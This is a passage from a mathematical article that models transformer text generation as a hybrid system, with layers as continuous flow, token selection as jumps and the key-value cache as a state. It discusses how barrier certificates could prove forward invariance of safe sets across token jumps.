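# Transformer text generation as a hybrid system: continuous activations, discrete token jumps and safety certificates

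## Background: how a transformer produces text and what a hybrid system is

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list. Each pass through the network computes with vectors of real numbers, and a slight change in a vector usually causes a slight change in later steps of the pass. At the end of the pass, a decoding rule selects one token from the list. The next pass starts from that token, and the exact position of the vector that led to it no longer matters.

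Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has long dealt with hybrid systems, which change smoothly for a while and then abruptly. Control theorists have developed ways to prove that such a system never leaves a region its designers regard as safe. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, lists several recent attempts to apply control theory to transformers. He objects that they routinely conflate the pass through the layers with the sequence of generated tokens, although the two processes take place in different mathematical spaces. Anyone adapting a safety proof to a language model has to keep these processes separate.

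### From a string of tokens to a list of scores

Pakniyat's running example is GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards. Its vocabulary, the list of available tokens, has 50,257 entries. The model stores an embedding for each entry, which is a vector of 768 learned numbers, and another vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy. A pass begins with the context, the sequence of prompt and output tokens so far. The model looks up each token's embedding, adds the vector for its position and stacks the results in a table with one row per token. This table is the hidden state before the first layer.

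Twelve layers then change the hidden state. Each one computes an update from the current state and adds it on:

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(h^{\ell}), \qquad \ell = 0, \dots, L-1,$$

where $\ell$ counts the layers, $L$ is their number and $f^{\ell}$ is the update that training has fixed for that layer. Part of the update is attention, which moves information between tokens. Attention computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including its own position, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. A mask blocks every later position. A small feed-forward network then works on each row separately. Before each of these operations a normalization step rescales the row to a standard size.

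Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, interprets the equation above as Euler's method with a step size of one. Euler's method is a standard way to solve a differential equation in small steps. Under this interpretation, the hidden state moves through the layers like a particle through a force field. This is an idealization. Real models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so we can't draw conclusions about long-run behavior. Whether a trained network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper also depends on how its designers initialize and scale the updates.

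After the last layer, the model uses only the last token's row to predict the next token. It normalizes this row and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives 50,257 real numbers, called logits, one for each token that could come next. The computation up to this point is deterministic, so the same context gives the same logits.

### Choosing the token

A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

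$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_{k} \exp(z_k/T)}.$$

The number $T > 0$ is the temperature. A low temperature increases the differences between logits, and a high one reduces them. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling, using a fixed rule to break ties. It is the limit of sampling as $T$ goes to zero.

Many systems truncate the distribution before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales what remains so that it sums to one. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold $p$, so the size of the group varies with the distribution. A vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 is enough to show the difference:

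| Decoding rule | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, $T = 0.5$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Sampling, $T = 1$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Sampling, $T = 2$ | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-k with $k = 2$, $T = 1$ | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Nucleus with $p = 0.9$, $T = 1$ | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-k with $k = 2$, $T = 2$ | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 |
| Nucleus with $p = 0.9$, $T = 2$ | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

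As Farid notes, truncation changes the distribution but not the structure of the process: drawing a token, appending it and running the network again. But the zeros in the table matter a lot for a safety proof. An exponential is never zero, so plain sampling gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero chance at every step, and a proof about everything the system could do has to cover all of them.

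Greedy decoding removes the randomness from token selection, but the selection is still abrupt. Pakniyat treats the context as a window that drops its oldest token once it is full. This makes the number of possible contexts finite, so a greedy run must eventually revisit one and then repeat forever. The number of contexts is very large, and the argument gives no useful estimate of when the repetition starts. Farid lets the context grow without limit, so the process never returns to an earlier state, and a loop is only a repeating pattern in the recent tokens.

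### What the key-value cache stores

The attention mask prevents each token from receiving information from later ones, so appending a token leaves the hidden states of all earlier tokens unchanged. Recomputing those states for each new token would waste a lot of work. The software therefore stores the earlier tokens' keys and values for every layer in a key-value cache and computes only the newest token's row. For GPT-2-small, the cache holds 18,432 numbers per token (a key and a value of 768 numbers each, in twelve layers).

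Engineers mostly regard the cache as a way to save time. Pakniyat proves that it is also a state in the control theorist's sense, meaning that the cache and the incoming token together determine the next logits and the next cache. Pakniyat also proves that these logits equal those of a full recomputation. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and covers appending a token, but not dropping the oldest token from a full window, because the remaining rows in the cache still carry information from the dropped token.

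### Systems that flow and jump

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how the state changes. In continuous time the rule is typically a differential equation, $\dot{x} = f(x)$, where $\dot{x}$ is the velocity of the state $x$. In discrete time the rule gives the next state directly, $x^{+} = g(x)$. A hybrid system combines both kinds of rule.

A thermostat is a standard example of a hybrid system. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, model a room whose temperature $\theta$ obeys $\dot\theta = -\theta$ while the radiator is off and $\dot\theta = -\theta + 25$ while it is on. The thermostat switches the radiator on somewhere between 16 and 18 degrees and off somewhere between 20 and 22, but the exact switching temperatures are unknown. The state is the pair $(q, \theta)$, where $\theta$ changes continuously and $q$ jumps between 0 (off) and 1 (on).

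Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel (2009), in *Robust Stability and Control for Systems That Combine Continuous-Time and Discrete-Time Dynamics*, put such systems into a single form:

$$x \in C:\ \dot{x} \in F(x), \qquad\qquad x \in D:\ x^{+} \in G(x).$$

The four ingredients, with their values for the thermostat, are these:

- The flow set $C$ contains the states in which smooth change may go on. For the thermostat these are "off with $\theta \ge 16$" and "on with $\theta \le 22$".
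- The flow map $F$ gives the velocity, here $-\theta$ or $-\theta + 25$ for the temperature and zero for $q$.
- The jump set $D$ contains the states in which a jump may occur: "off with $\theta \le 18$" and "on with $\theta \ge 20$".
- The jump map $G$ gives the state just after the jump. Here it flips $q$ and leaves $\theta$ alone.

The sets $C$ and $D$ overlap. At 17 degrees with the radiator off, the model allows the room to go on cooling or the radiator to come on. At 16 degrees only the jump is possible. The maps can also allow more than one outcome, so the model uses $\in$ instead of an equals sign, since $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ can be sets with several members. Goebel and colleagues say readers can usually think of ordinary equations and lose little. The more general form is useful for text because, under sampling, many different tokens can follow the same hidden state, and $G(x)$ can contain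 a successor for each.

A trajectory of such a system is described in hybrid time, which counts jumps as well as elapsed time. Suppose the room starts at 20 degrees with the radiator off, and the thermostat happens to switch at 17 and then at 21. Solving the equations puts the first jump at $t = \ln(20/17) \approx 0.163$ and the second at $t \approx 0.856$. The radiator is both off and on at time 0.163, so elapsed time alone does not identify the state. With the jump count $j$ included, the state is $(0, 17)$ at $(t, j) = (0.163, 0)$ and $(1, 17)$ at $(0.163, 1)$. The set of all pairs $(t, j)$ that a trajectory passes through is its hybrid time domain, a staircase of intervals with one step per jump.

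*Two-Timescale Asymptotic Simulations of Hybrid Inclusions with Applications to Stochastic Hybrid Optimization* (2026) gives the conditions for a function on such a staircase to count as a solution. A solution must start in $C \cup D$. Along each interval it must stay in $C$ and, at almost every instant, have a velocity from $F$. At each jump it must go from a point $x$ of $D$ to a point of $G(x)$. When the system also has an input, as in *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026), $C$ and $D$ contain pairs of a state and an input. Methods that steer a language model by correcting its hidden state need this version with inputs.

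A bouncing ball's jumps change a continuous quantity, unlike a thermostat's, which leave the temperature unchanged. The ball has height $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, which change continuously under gravity while it is in the air. When it hits the floor, its velocity jumps from $x_2$ to $-c\,x_2$. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, each flight lasts $c$ times as long as the one before, so the flight times add up to a finite total and the ball bounces infinitely often in a finite time. Johansson and colleagues call this the Zeno phenomenon. Elapsed time never passes that total, but the jump count $j$ in hybrid time grows without bound.

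### Safe sets and forward invariance

To ask whether a system is safe, one first picks a function $B$ of the state and declares safe the states where it is zero or positive:

$$K = \{x \in C \cup D : B(x) \ge 0\}.$$

This $K$ is the safe set. It is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. In symbols, for every solution $\phi$ with $\phi(0,0) \in K$,

$$\phi(t,j) \in K \quad \text{for all } (t,j) \text{ in the hybrid time domain of } \phi.$$

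Chai and Sanfelice (2020), in *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)*, use the same definition in words. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, are stricter about names: they call this property forward pre-invariance and speak of forward invariance only if, in addition, every trajectory that cannot be extended runs on for unbounded hybrid time. Generated text normally stops at an end marker or a length limit, so the weaker property is the right one to ask for, under the shorter name. (They also put the safe set where $B$ is zero or negative, so their inequalities need a change of sign.)

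A set is forward invariant only if every possible run that starts in it stays in it. For the sloppy thermostat, the range from 16 to 22 degrees is forward invariant, but the range from 17 to 21 is not. Even though many runs stay between 17 and 21, the model allows the temperature to fall to 16 before the heater switches on. By the same standard, a token with a probability of one in a million counts as possible.

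Maghenem and Sanfelice describe two ways a trajectory can leave a closed safe set. It can flow across the boundary, or it can jump from a point inside to a point outside without touching the boundary. The ball shows that ruling out the first doesn't rule out the second. Suppose a state is safe if the ball's total energy is at most some limit. Gravity conserves energy in flight, so the flow never leaves the set. A floor with $c < 1$ removes energy at each bounce, so the set is forward invariant. If a pinball bumper with $c = 1.2$ replaces the floor, each bounce multiplies the energy by 1.44. A ball that starts with more than about 69% of the permitted energy then leaves the safe set at the first bounce, even though the proof about the flight still holds.

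A transformer's token jump is more drastic than either example, since it replaces the final hidden state with a token's embedding as the starting point of the next pass. Many of the smooth arguments concern what happens between two such jumps. Whether a proof that trajectories stay in a safe set still holds across a jump depends on what it must establish about the jump map, in the form of inequalities on $B$, and on whether anyone can check those inequalities for a vocabulary of realistic size.

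Even a complete proof would apply only to the set $K$. Maghenem and Sanfelice describe safety as the existence of a forward invariant set that contains all the starting states and does not overlap the region the designer considers unsafe. That region is easy to write down for a ball or a room, but not for text. Pakniyat notes that distances between contexts, or between their embeddings, do not in general measure whether the model has done a task correctly. He therefore adds a separate evaluator, and his results about errors rest on assumptions that the architecture does not guarantee. Harmfulness also needs a separate evaluator. If a researcher defines $K$ by a classifier that scores hidden states, forward invariance guarantees that the score never drops below zero, but a harmful sentence that the classifier scores above zero also lies inside $K$, so the guarantee does not rule it out.

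## Decoding written as a hybrid system

A hybrid model of text generation needs a state, a rule for the flow and a rule for the jump. The state has three parts: the context $s$, the hidden state $h$ at the current depth, and a depth timer $\tau$, which tracks how far the forward pass has gone through the $L$ layers. The state includes the timer because each layer has its own weights, so $h$ alone does not determine how $h$ changes next.

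During a pass the context stays fixed, the timer rises at speed one and the hidden state follows the layers:

$$C = \{(s,h,\tau) : 0 \le \tau \le L\}, \qquad \dot s = 0, \quad \dot h = f(\tau, h), \quad \dot\tau = 1.$$

The velocity $f(\tau,\cdot)$ is the update of layer $\ell$ while $\tau$ lies between $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) likewise holds each layer's weights constant over an interval of depth, and compares the resulting differential equation with the usual layer-by-layer recursion.

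When the timer reaches $L$, the decoding rule picks a token and the next pass begins:

$$D = \{(s,h,\tau) : \tau = L\}, \qquad G(s,h,L) = \{\,(s \circ w,\; E(s \circ w),\; 0) : w \in W(h)\,\}.$$

Here $s \circ w$ is the string $s$ with the token $w$ appended, and $E$ turns a string into its table of embeddings. $W(h)$ is the set of tokens that the decoding rule can pick given the final hidden state $h$. It has one member under greedy decoding and $k$ members under top-k sampling, and it is the whole vocabulary under plain sampling. The jump map gives the possible next states but not their probabilities. If $s$ ends in an end marker, the state is not in $D$ and the trajectory stops.

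The table gains a row at every jump. Reserving rows for the longest context the model accepts can keep the state at a fixed size. For GPT-2-small, this takes 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers, most of which start at zero.

With a key-value cache, the hidden state shrinks to the newest token's row, and the system's state also includes the stored keys and values. Each pass adds to the cache, and the jump replaces only the row and leaves the cache unchanged.

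A timer triggers each jump at depth $L$, regardless of the hidden state, whereas the thermostat switches according to temperature. Consecutive jumps are $L$ apart, so a trajectory makes at most $t/L + 1$ jumps by time $t$ and cannot make infinitely many in a finite time, as the bouncing ball does. There is also no choice between flowing and jumping, since any further flow at $\tau = L$ would leave $C$. However, every hidden state at depth $L$ belongs to the jump set, so a safety proof must account for jumps from every safe hidden state at that depth.

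### An example with two tokens

The following system is a constructed example. It does not come from a trained model, and it is small enough to solve by hand. The vocabulary consists of the tokens A and B, the hidden state is a single number $x$, and a pass runs from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$:

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = -x, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the decoder picks A if $x(1) \ge 0.7$ and B otherwise. Token A resets $x$ to 2, and token B resets it to −2. The token cell of A, meaning the set of final hidden states that lead to A, is thus everything from 0.7 upwards, and the token cell of B is everything below. The safe set is $x \ge -1$, which corresponds to the safety function $B(x) = x + 1$. (The function $B(x)$ has nothing to do with the token B.)

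The solution of the equation is $x(\tau) = x(0)\,e^{-\tau}$. A pass that starts from 2 ends at $2/e \approx 0.7358$, about 0.036 above the threshold. The decoder picks A and the next pass starts from 2 again, so the output repeats A forever. The hidden state stays between $2/e$ and 2.

A pass that starts from −2 ends at −0.7358, so B repeats as well. Each of these passes starts outside the safe set, enters it at $\tau = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and ends with a jump that takes the state out again.

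The example has no attention or cache, so each new pass depends only on the last token, whereas in a real model it depends on the whole string.

### Layer depth, token time and mode switches

Pakniyat uses three separate counters. The first, $\ell$, counts the layers within a pass, which is deterministic and always ends after $L$ steps. The generation time $t$ counts tokens, and $k$ counts switches between generating text and running an external tool. The counters also advance at different physical speeds. Layers run at hardware speed, tokens come at nearly regular intervals, and tool calls occur at times that can't be known in advance because the generated text triggers them.

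Farid also distinguishes three clocks (depth, training and generation), but they are not quite the same three. One tick of the generation clock contains a complete run of the depth clock. Each training step changes the weights slightly, but generation does not change them, so the functions $f$ and $E$ are fixed during decoding.

| Process | Pakniyat | Farid | Hybrid model above |
|---|---|---|---|
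| Passing through the layers | Index $\ell$ | Clock 1 | Flow, measured by $\tau$ |
| Updating the weights | Weights fixed | Clock 2 | Weights fixed |
| Adding tokens | Index $t$ | Clock 3 | Jumps, counted by $j$ |
| Calling tools | Index $k$ | No separate clock | Not included |

"Hybrid" has a narrower meaning in Pakniyat's paper. The jumps are the mode switches at tool calls, and ordinary generation is a random recursion in discrete time, with the whole forward pass inside the formula for the next token's probabilities. This formulation is enough for questions about text, but a safety function defined on hidden states requires a model that explicitly represents the states inside a pass. The model above therefore has a jump at every token.

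Equations can count layers and generation steps separately and still leave out the token choice. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish a "vertical" trajectory, which follows one token through the layers, from a "horizontal" one, which follows the newest token's hidden state from one generation step to the next. They write the horizontal motion as $H_{t+1} = F(H_t)$, where $H_t$ is a window of hidden states and $F$ is made up of attention, feed-forward and normalization layers. This formula contains no token, so taken literally it would carry a tiny change in a hidden state smoothly into the next step. In real decoding, the change can reach the next step only through the stored keys and values or by changing which token is chosen. Jaca and colleagues observed that nearby trajectories diverged intermittently and in jumps, as one would expect if they separate mainly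 when a token differs.

### When layers approximate a differential equation

How well a differential equation describes the finite steps of a real transformer depends on assumptions about the weights.

Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, spell out what such an approximation requires. They write a layer as an attention update $U$ followed by a feed-forward update $V$, and multiply both by a spacing $\delta$:

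$$y = h^{\ell} + \delta\, U(t_\ell, h^{\ell}), \qquad h^{\ell+1} = y + \delta\, V(t_\ell, y), \qquad t_\ell = \ell\delta.$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is an ordinary layer. Making $\delta$ smaller does not yet define a limit, because one also has to say which layers the deeper networks contain. Bethencourt de León and Holm fix $U$ and $V$ once, as functions of a continuous depth, and give each layer the maps found at its own depth $t_\ell$. Neighboring layers then become more and more alike as the network gets deeper. They also assume that $U$ and $V$ are locally Lipschitz, which means that on any bounded region the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Under these assumptions, a single layer differs from the exact solution of

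$$\dot h = U(t,h) + V(t,h)$$

by at most a constant times $\delta^2$. Over a fixed total depth the number of layers grows like $1/\delta$, so by a standard argument the accumulated error is at most proportional to $\delta$. Part of the error comes from the order of operations: the feed-forward network receives a hidden state that attention has already changed, and the differential equation adds both updates at the same point. The derivation leaves out normalization and the attention mask.

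*Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves a simpler approximation theorem under stronger assumptions. It assumes that all $N$ layers share one Lipschitz map and that each takes a step of size $1/N$. The error is then at most a constant times $1/N$, which is the textbook bound for Euler's method. Ordinary transformers have different weights in every layer, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

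Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, come closer to the way engineers train models. They draw the initial weights of each layer independently and train with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. Independent draws do not become alike in neighboring layers, however deep the network is, so the limiting equation cannot follow the individual layers. It follows the average update over the distribution of the weights at each depth. For a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads per layer, Gibson and Reisinger prove that the error shrinks at the rate

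$$L^{-1} + L^{-1/3} H^{-1/2}.$$

The theorem requires updates scaled by $1/L$. Other work they cite uses a scale of $1/\sqrt{L}$ and obtains stochastic differential equations instead, in which noise remains however deep the network gets. Their theorem covers attention without the causal mask and leaves out feed-forward networks and normalization. They regard it as relevant to image models and to models that fill in masked words, neither of which generates text from left to right. Leaving out the feed-forward networks is a substantial omission because, as Pakniyat points out, they contain more than two thirds of a transformer's parameters outside the embeddings.

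Trained language models appear to resemble a smooth flow only in part. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the hidden state in Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The first and last layers turn it by nearly a right angle. Most layers in between turn it by small and similar angles, and in deeper models these angles shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, as they would in a discretized flow. But consecutive updates in the trained models barely correlate, whereas consecutive steps in a smooth flow point in almost the same direction.

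They also studied how the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes, depends on depth. In a controlled experiment, they trained shallow networks to imitate a deep one. When all layers of the deep network shared the same weights, so that its hidden state followed a smooth path, the part of the loss due to limited depth fell as about the inverse third power of depth once training had converged. When the layers had independent weights, it fell as about the inverse first power. For real language models, a fit to around 200 published results gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers make similar, noisy corrections whose errors average out, rather than steps along a smooth path. The exponent alone is weak evidence for this, because the smooth case also gave values near one when training stopped too early. The low correlation between updates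 is more direct evidence against smoothness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

A network can be designed to have a continuous flow. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (Jemley, 2026) replaces two of the six layers of a small transformer (about 30 million parameters) with a learned velocity function that a numerical solver integrates over depth. To check that the block had learned a flow and not four separate layers, Jemley ran it with the four Euler steps used in training and again with a precise adaptive solver. The two trajectories differed by 0.068%. Jemley takes this as proof of a continuous flow, but almost any smooth velocity function of moderate size would pass this test, because the block multiplies its velocity by a factor that training had lowered to 0.065, which makes the steps short.

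For a safety proof, the size of the approximation error matters less than its size relative to the distance from the nearest token boundary. The two-token example makes this concrete. Replace its flow with $N$ layers, each of which subtracts $x/N$ from $x$. Starting from 2, the pass then ends at $2(1 - 1/N)^N$:

| Layers | Final $x$ | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 4 | 0.6328 | B |
| 10 | 0.6974 | B |
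| 11 | 0.7010 | A |
| 12 | 0.7040 | A |
| 24 | 0.7202 | A |
| 96 | 0.7319 | A |
| Continuous flow | 0.7358 | A |

The error falls from 0.032 at 12 layers to 0.016 at 24, in line with Fein-Ashley's bound. With ten layers or fewer, the decoder picks B where the differential equation predicts A. The next pass then starts from −2, outside the safe set, and every later token is B. A correct proof that the continuous system stays safe when it starts from 2 would therefore not guarantee that the ten-layer network stays safe. Extending the proof to the network requires an error bound smaller than 0.036, the distance between the final hidden state and the threshold.

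The alternative is to drop the approximation and treat the layers as jumps too. The timer becomes a layer counter $\ell$, and the whole system is

$$(s,h,\ell)^{+} \in \begin{cases} \{(s,\; h + f^{\ell}(h),\; \ell+1)\} & \text{if } \ell < L,\\[2pt] \{(s \circ w,\; E(s \circ w),\; 0) : w \in W(h)\} & \text{if } \ell = L. \end{cases}$$

A pass now consists of $L$ layer steps and one token jump, exactly as in the software. However, arguments about velocities no longer work inside the pass, because a layer step of finite size can jump across the boundary of the safe set, just as a token jump can.

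### From hidden states back to strings

If nobody interferes with the activations, the string $s$ determines the entire state just after a jump. Without a cache, this follows directly because the state is $(s, E(s), 0)$. With a cache, it needs proof because keys and values from earlier passes remain after the jump.

Pakniyat's result that the cache is an exact state supplies that proof. If $X(s)$ is the cache for the string $s$, and $z(s)$ stands for the logits that follow it, then

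$$X(s \circ w) = \varphi(X(s), w), \qquad z(s \circ w) = \eta(X(s), w)$$

for two fixed functions $\varphi$ and $\eta$. The prompt determines the first cache, and each later cache follows from the one before and the new token. After any number of jumps, the cache is thus still a function of the string.

It follows that the probabilities of the next token depend on the string alone. An observer who looks at the hybrid system only just after each jump sees a Markov chain on strings, which is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state:

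$$\Pr(s \to s \circ w) = p(w \mid s).$$

The reduction also covers safety functions defined on hidden states. Let $h_s(\tau)$ be the path that the hidden state takes during the pass that starts from $E(s)$. Every state that the system reaches has the form $(s, h_s(\tau), \tau)$. A safety function $B$ therefore sorts the strings into two groups, and the good group is

$$S = \{\, s : B(s, h_s(\tau), \tau) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } \tau \in [0, L] \,\}.$$

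Starting from a given prompt, the system stays safe if and only if the prompt and every string it can generate from that prompt belong to $S$. In this formulation, the continuous part of the model only computes whether a string belongs to $S$ and which tokens can follow it. The question is still hard because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. A proof about every hidden state in some region of space also covers many states that no string produces. In the two-token example, a pass that follows a jump can start only from 2 or −2.

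With Pakniyat's fixed window, the chain is finite, with about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts for GPT-2-small's window of 1,024 tokens. A finite chain has at least one stationary distribution, which is an assignment of probabilities to contexts that stays the same after one more step of generation. Pakniyat also uses the number of contexts as an upper bound on both the time before greedy output starts to repeat and the length of the repeating part.

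Plain sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so generation can get from any full window to any other within 1,024 steps. If generation never stops, the only nonempty forward-invariant set of full windows is therefore the set of all full windows. Farid's growing contexts never recur, so standard results about stationary distributions do not apply directly. One can still ask which sets of contexts trap the chain and for how long, and Farid measures this for repetition loops.

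Once the window is full, whether Pakniyat's finite chain is exact also depends on how the software removes old tokens. The chain is exact if the software cuts the string and recomputes everything. GPT-2-small needs this recomputation for an exact result, because every remaining token moves to a new position and its old keys and values are no longer correct. Other software deletes only the oldest cache entry. The remaining entries still carry information from deleted tokens, so two runs with the same last 1,024 tokens can continue differently. The full string since the start of the prompt still determines the cache, so generation is still a Markov chain on full strings, but it is no longer a finite chain on windows.

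### States that the string does not determine

The reduction fails when the cache contains information that is not in the string. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a model chooses between the answers 17 and 15, both correct. The experimenters edited the output of a feed-forward network in layer 29 at the position just before the answer, and removed the edit once the model had processed the prompt. Both the edited and unedited runs then produced the digit 1. At that point the two strings were identical and no edit was active, but the unedited run continued with 7 and the edited run with 5.

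The edit's effect remained in the cache. The edit came after attention in layer 29, so it could not alter the keys and values of layers 0 to 29, but it could alter those of layers 30 to 35 at that position. The unedited run favored 17 by 0.390 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the edited run favored 15 by 0.030. When the experimenters copied the edited cache state of layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run, its margin for 17 shrank to 0.104. The reverse replacement brought the edited run back to 17, with a margin of 0.257. These two layers therefore accounted for about two thirds of the effect. Replacing values produced about 54% of the movement, and replacing keys about 14%. The edited answer won by a very small margin, so this case is little evidence of how often such edits change a token, but a single case is enough to serve as a counterexample to the reduction.

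Several techniques deliberately write to the cache, so the visible string alone no longer determines what comes next. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and every later token attends to the changed entries. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) adds steering vectors only to the cached values, because the model encodes positions by rotating the keys, which makes arithmetic on them destructive.

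*Knowledge Packs* also injects caches that the model has computed from ordinary text, instead of putting that text in the prompt. A string still determines the state, but it is longer than the one the user sees, and a safety proof has to start from the longer string. Prefix tuning, an older technique that the paper contrasts with its own, places trained vectors in front of the prompt. These vectors need not match the embedding of any text, so there may be no string to which the reduction could apply. Jaca and colleagues added small random vectors to the embeddings of a prompt, and the result may not match any text either.

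Some departures result from saving time. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes systems that compute the cache for a passage once and reuse it in other contexts. The stored entries don't reflect the text that now precedes the passage. CacheBlend recomputes about 15% of the tokens to restore the missing connections, and another system recomputes only a few tokens at the boundaries between passages. The resulting cache approximates the one computed from the full string, and the difference depends on where the stored pieces came from. Jaca and colleagues cite work showing that two runs on the same string can diverge even without such shortcuts, because floating-point rounding varies with how the hardware groups requests into batches.

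The reduction still holds under some interventions. If a fixed rule corrects the hidden state in every pass, from the first prompt token on, and uses only the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens, then the corrected cache is again a function of the string. The rule has turned the model into a different model with different token probabilities. Such a rule can be a constant steering vector or a controller that computes its correction from the current hidden state. If the rule applies only to generated tokens, the string alone no longer determines the cache, because a sentence typed by the user leaves a different cache from the same sentence written by the model. Adding a marker for the end of the prompt fixes this.

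More generally, one can restore the Markov property by adding to the state whatever the string leaves out:

$$(s, u) \to (s \circ w, u^{+}),$$

where $u$ records the edits that still affect the cache and $u^{+}$ is the updated record. For a single known edit, $u$ can be a label. For arbitrary edits it has to contain the altered keys and values themselves, which are real numbers, and a certificate over strings alone then no longer covers the system.

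## What a barrier certificate must prove across a jump

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ satisfying inequalities that prove a set is forward invariant. These inequalities can be checked one state at a time, without computing any trajectories. In a hybrid system, they must cover both the velocities and the outcomes of jumps.

### The theorem and its proof

Maghenem and Sanfelice prove the theorem for hybrid systems in the general form with flow set $C$, flow map $F$, jump set $D$ and jump map $G$. Let $B$ be continuously differentiable and let the safe set $K = \{x \in C \cup D : B(x) \ge 0\}$ be closed. With the sign convention used here, $K$ is forward invariant if three conditions hold:

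$$
\begin{aligned}
\textbf{flow:}\quad & \langle \nabla B(x), v \rangle \ge 0 && \text{for all } x \in C \text{ just outside } K \text{ and all admissible } v \in F(x),\\
\textbf{jump:}\quad & B(x^{+}) \ge 0 && \text{for all } x \in D \cap K \text{ and all } x^{+} \in G(x),\\
\textbf{domain:}\quad & G(x) \subset C \cup D && \text{for all } x \in D \cap K.
\end{aligned}
$$

The product $\langle \nabla B(x), v \rangle$ is the rate at which $B$ changes when the state moves with velocity $v$. "Just outside" means in some neighborhood of the boundary of $K$, on the side where $B$ is negative. A velocity is admissible if it does not point straight out of the flow set.

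The theorem also assumes that $G(x)$ is never empty on $D$, that $F$ is locally bounded with nonempty, convex values, and that limits of allowed velocities at nearby states are also allowed. The decoding model does not yet meet these conditions, because its velocity changes abruptly where one layer ends and the next begins. It meets them if $F$ contains both layers' updates and all their weighted averages at those depths. This change does not affect the trajectories, because the timer passes each such depth in an instant.

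To prove the theorem, suppose that a trajectory starts in $K$ and leaves it. If it leaves by a jump, it goes from a state in $D \cap K$ to a state $x^{+}$ outside $K$. By the domain condition $x^{+}$ lies in $C \cup D$, so it can be outside $K$ only if $B(x^{+}) < 0$, which contradicts the jump condition. If it leaves by flowing, there is a time $t_1$ at which $B = 0$ and a short interval afterwards in which $B < 0$. For any $t_2$ in that interval,

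$$B(x(t_2)) - B(x(t_1)) = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \langle \nabla B(x(t)), \dot x(t) \rangle \, dt \ \ge\ 0$$

by the flow condition. But the left side is negative, so this is impossible too.

The jump condition is both necessary and sufficient. If any state in $D \cap K$ has a possible successor outside $K$, a trajectory can start there and jump out of $K$. The flow condition is only sufficient, and it places no restriction on $B$ deep inside $K$, where $B$ may decrease.

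The flow condition concerns states outside the safe set because a check on the boundary alone can miss solutions that leave the set. Maghenem and Sanfelice show this with an example in the plane, where the velocity is $(1, \sqrt{|x_2|})$ and the safe set is $x_2 \le 0$, so $B = -x_2$. On the boundary, the velocity is parallel to the boundary, so the rate of change of $B$ is zero. Yet the solution $x(t) = (t, t^2/4)$ starts on the boundary and leaves the safe set immediately. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, which allows several trajectories to start from the same point.

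Checking only the boundary is enough under further assumptions, mainly that $F$ is Lipschitz or nearly so and that the gradient of $B$ does not vanish on the boundary. There is an extra requirement where the boundary of $K$ meets the edge of the flow set. Transformer layers with smooth activation functions are locally Lipschitz, so the gradient condition is the bigger concern in practice, particularly if $B$ is a learned classifier. If the gradient vanishes, an unsafe system can pass the check. Suppose $B(x) = -x^3$ and the state moves at a constant velocity of 1. At the boundary, $x = 0$, the rate of change of $B$ is $-3x^2 = 0$, which passes, but the state crosses from the safe side to the unsafe side.

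### From hybrid automata to hybrid inclusions

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, developed certificates for hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of locations, such as "on" and "off" for a thermostat, and each location has its own differential equation. The certificate consists of one function $B_l$ per location $l$. It must be nonnegative at the starting states and negative at the unsafe ones. The functions are linked by a condition on every possible transition from a state $x'$ in location $l'$ to a state $x$ in location $l$:

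$$B_{l'}(x') \ge 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ B_l(x) \ge 0.$$

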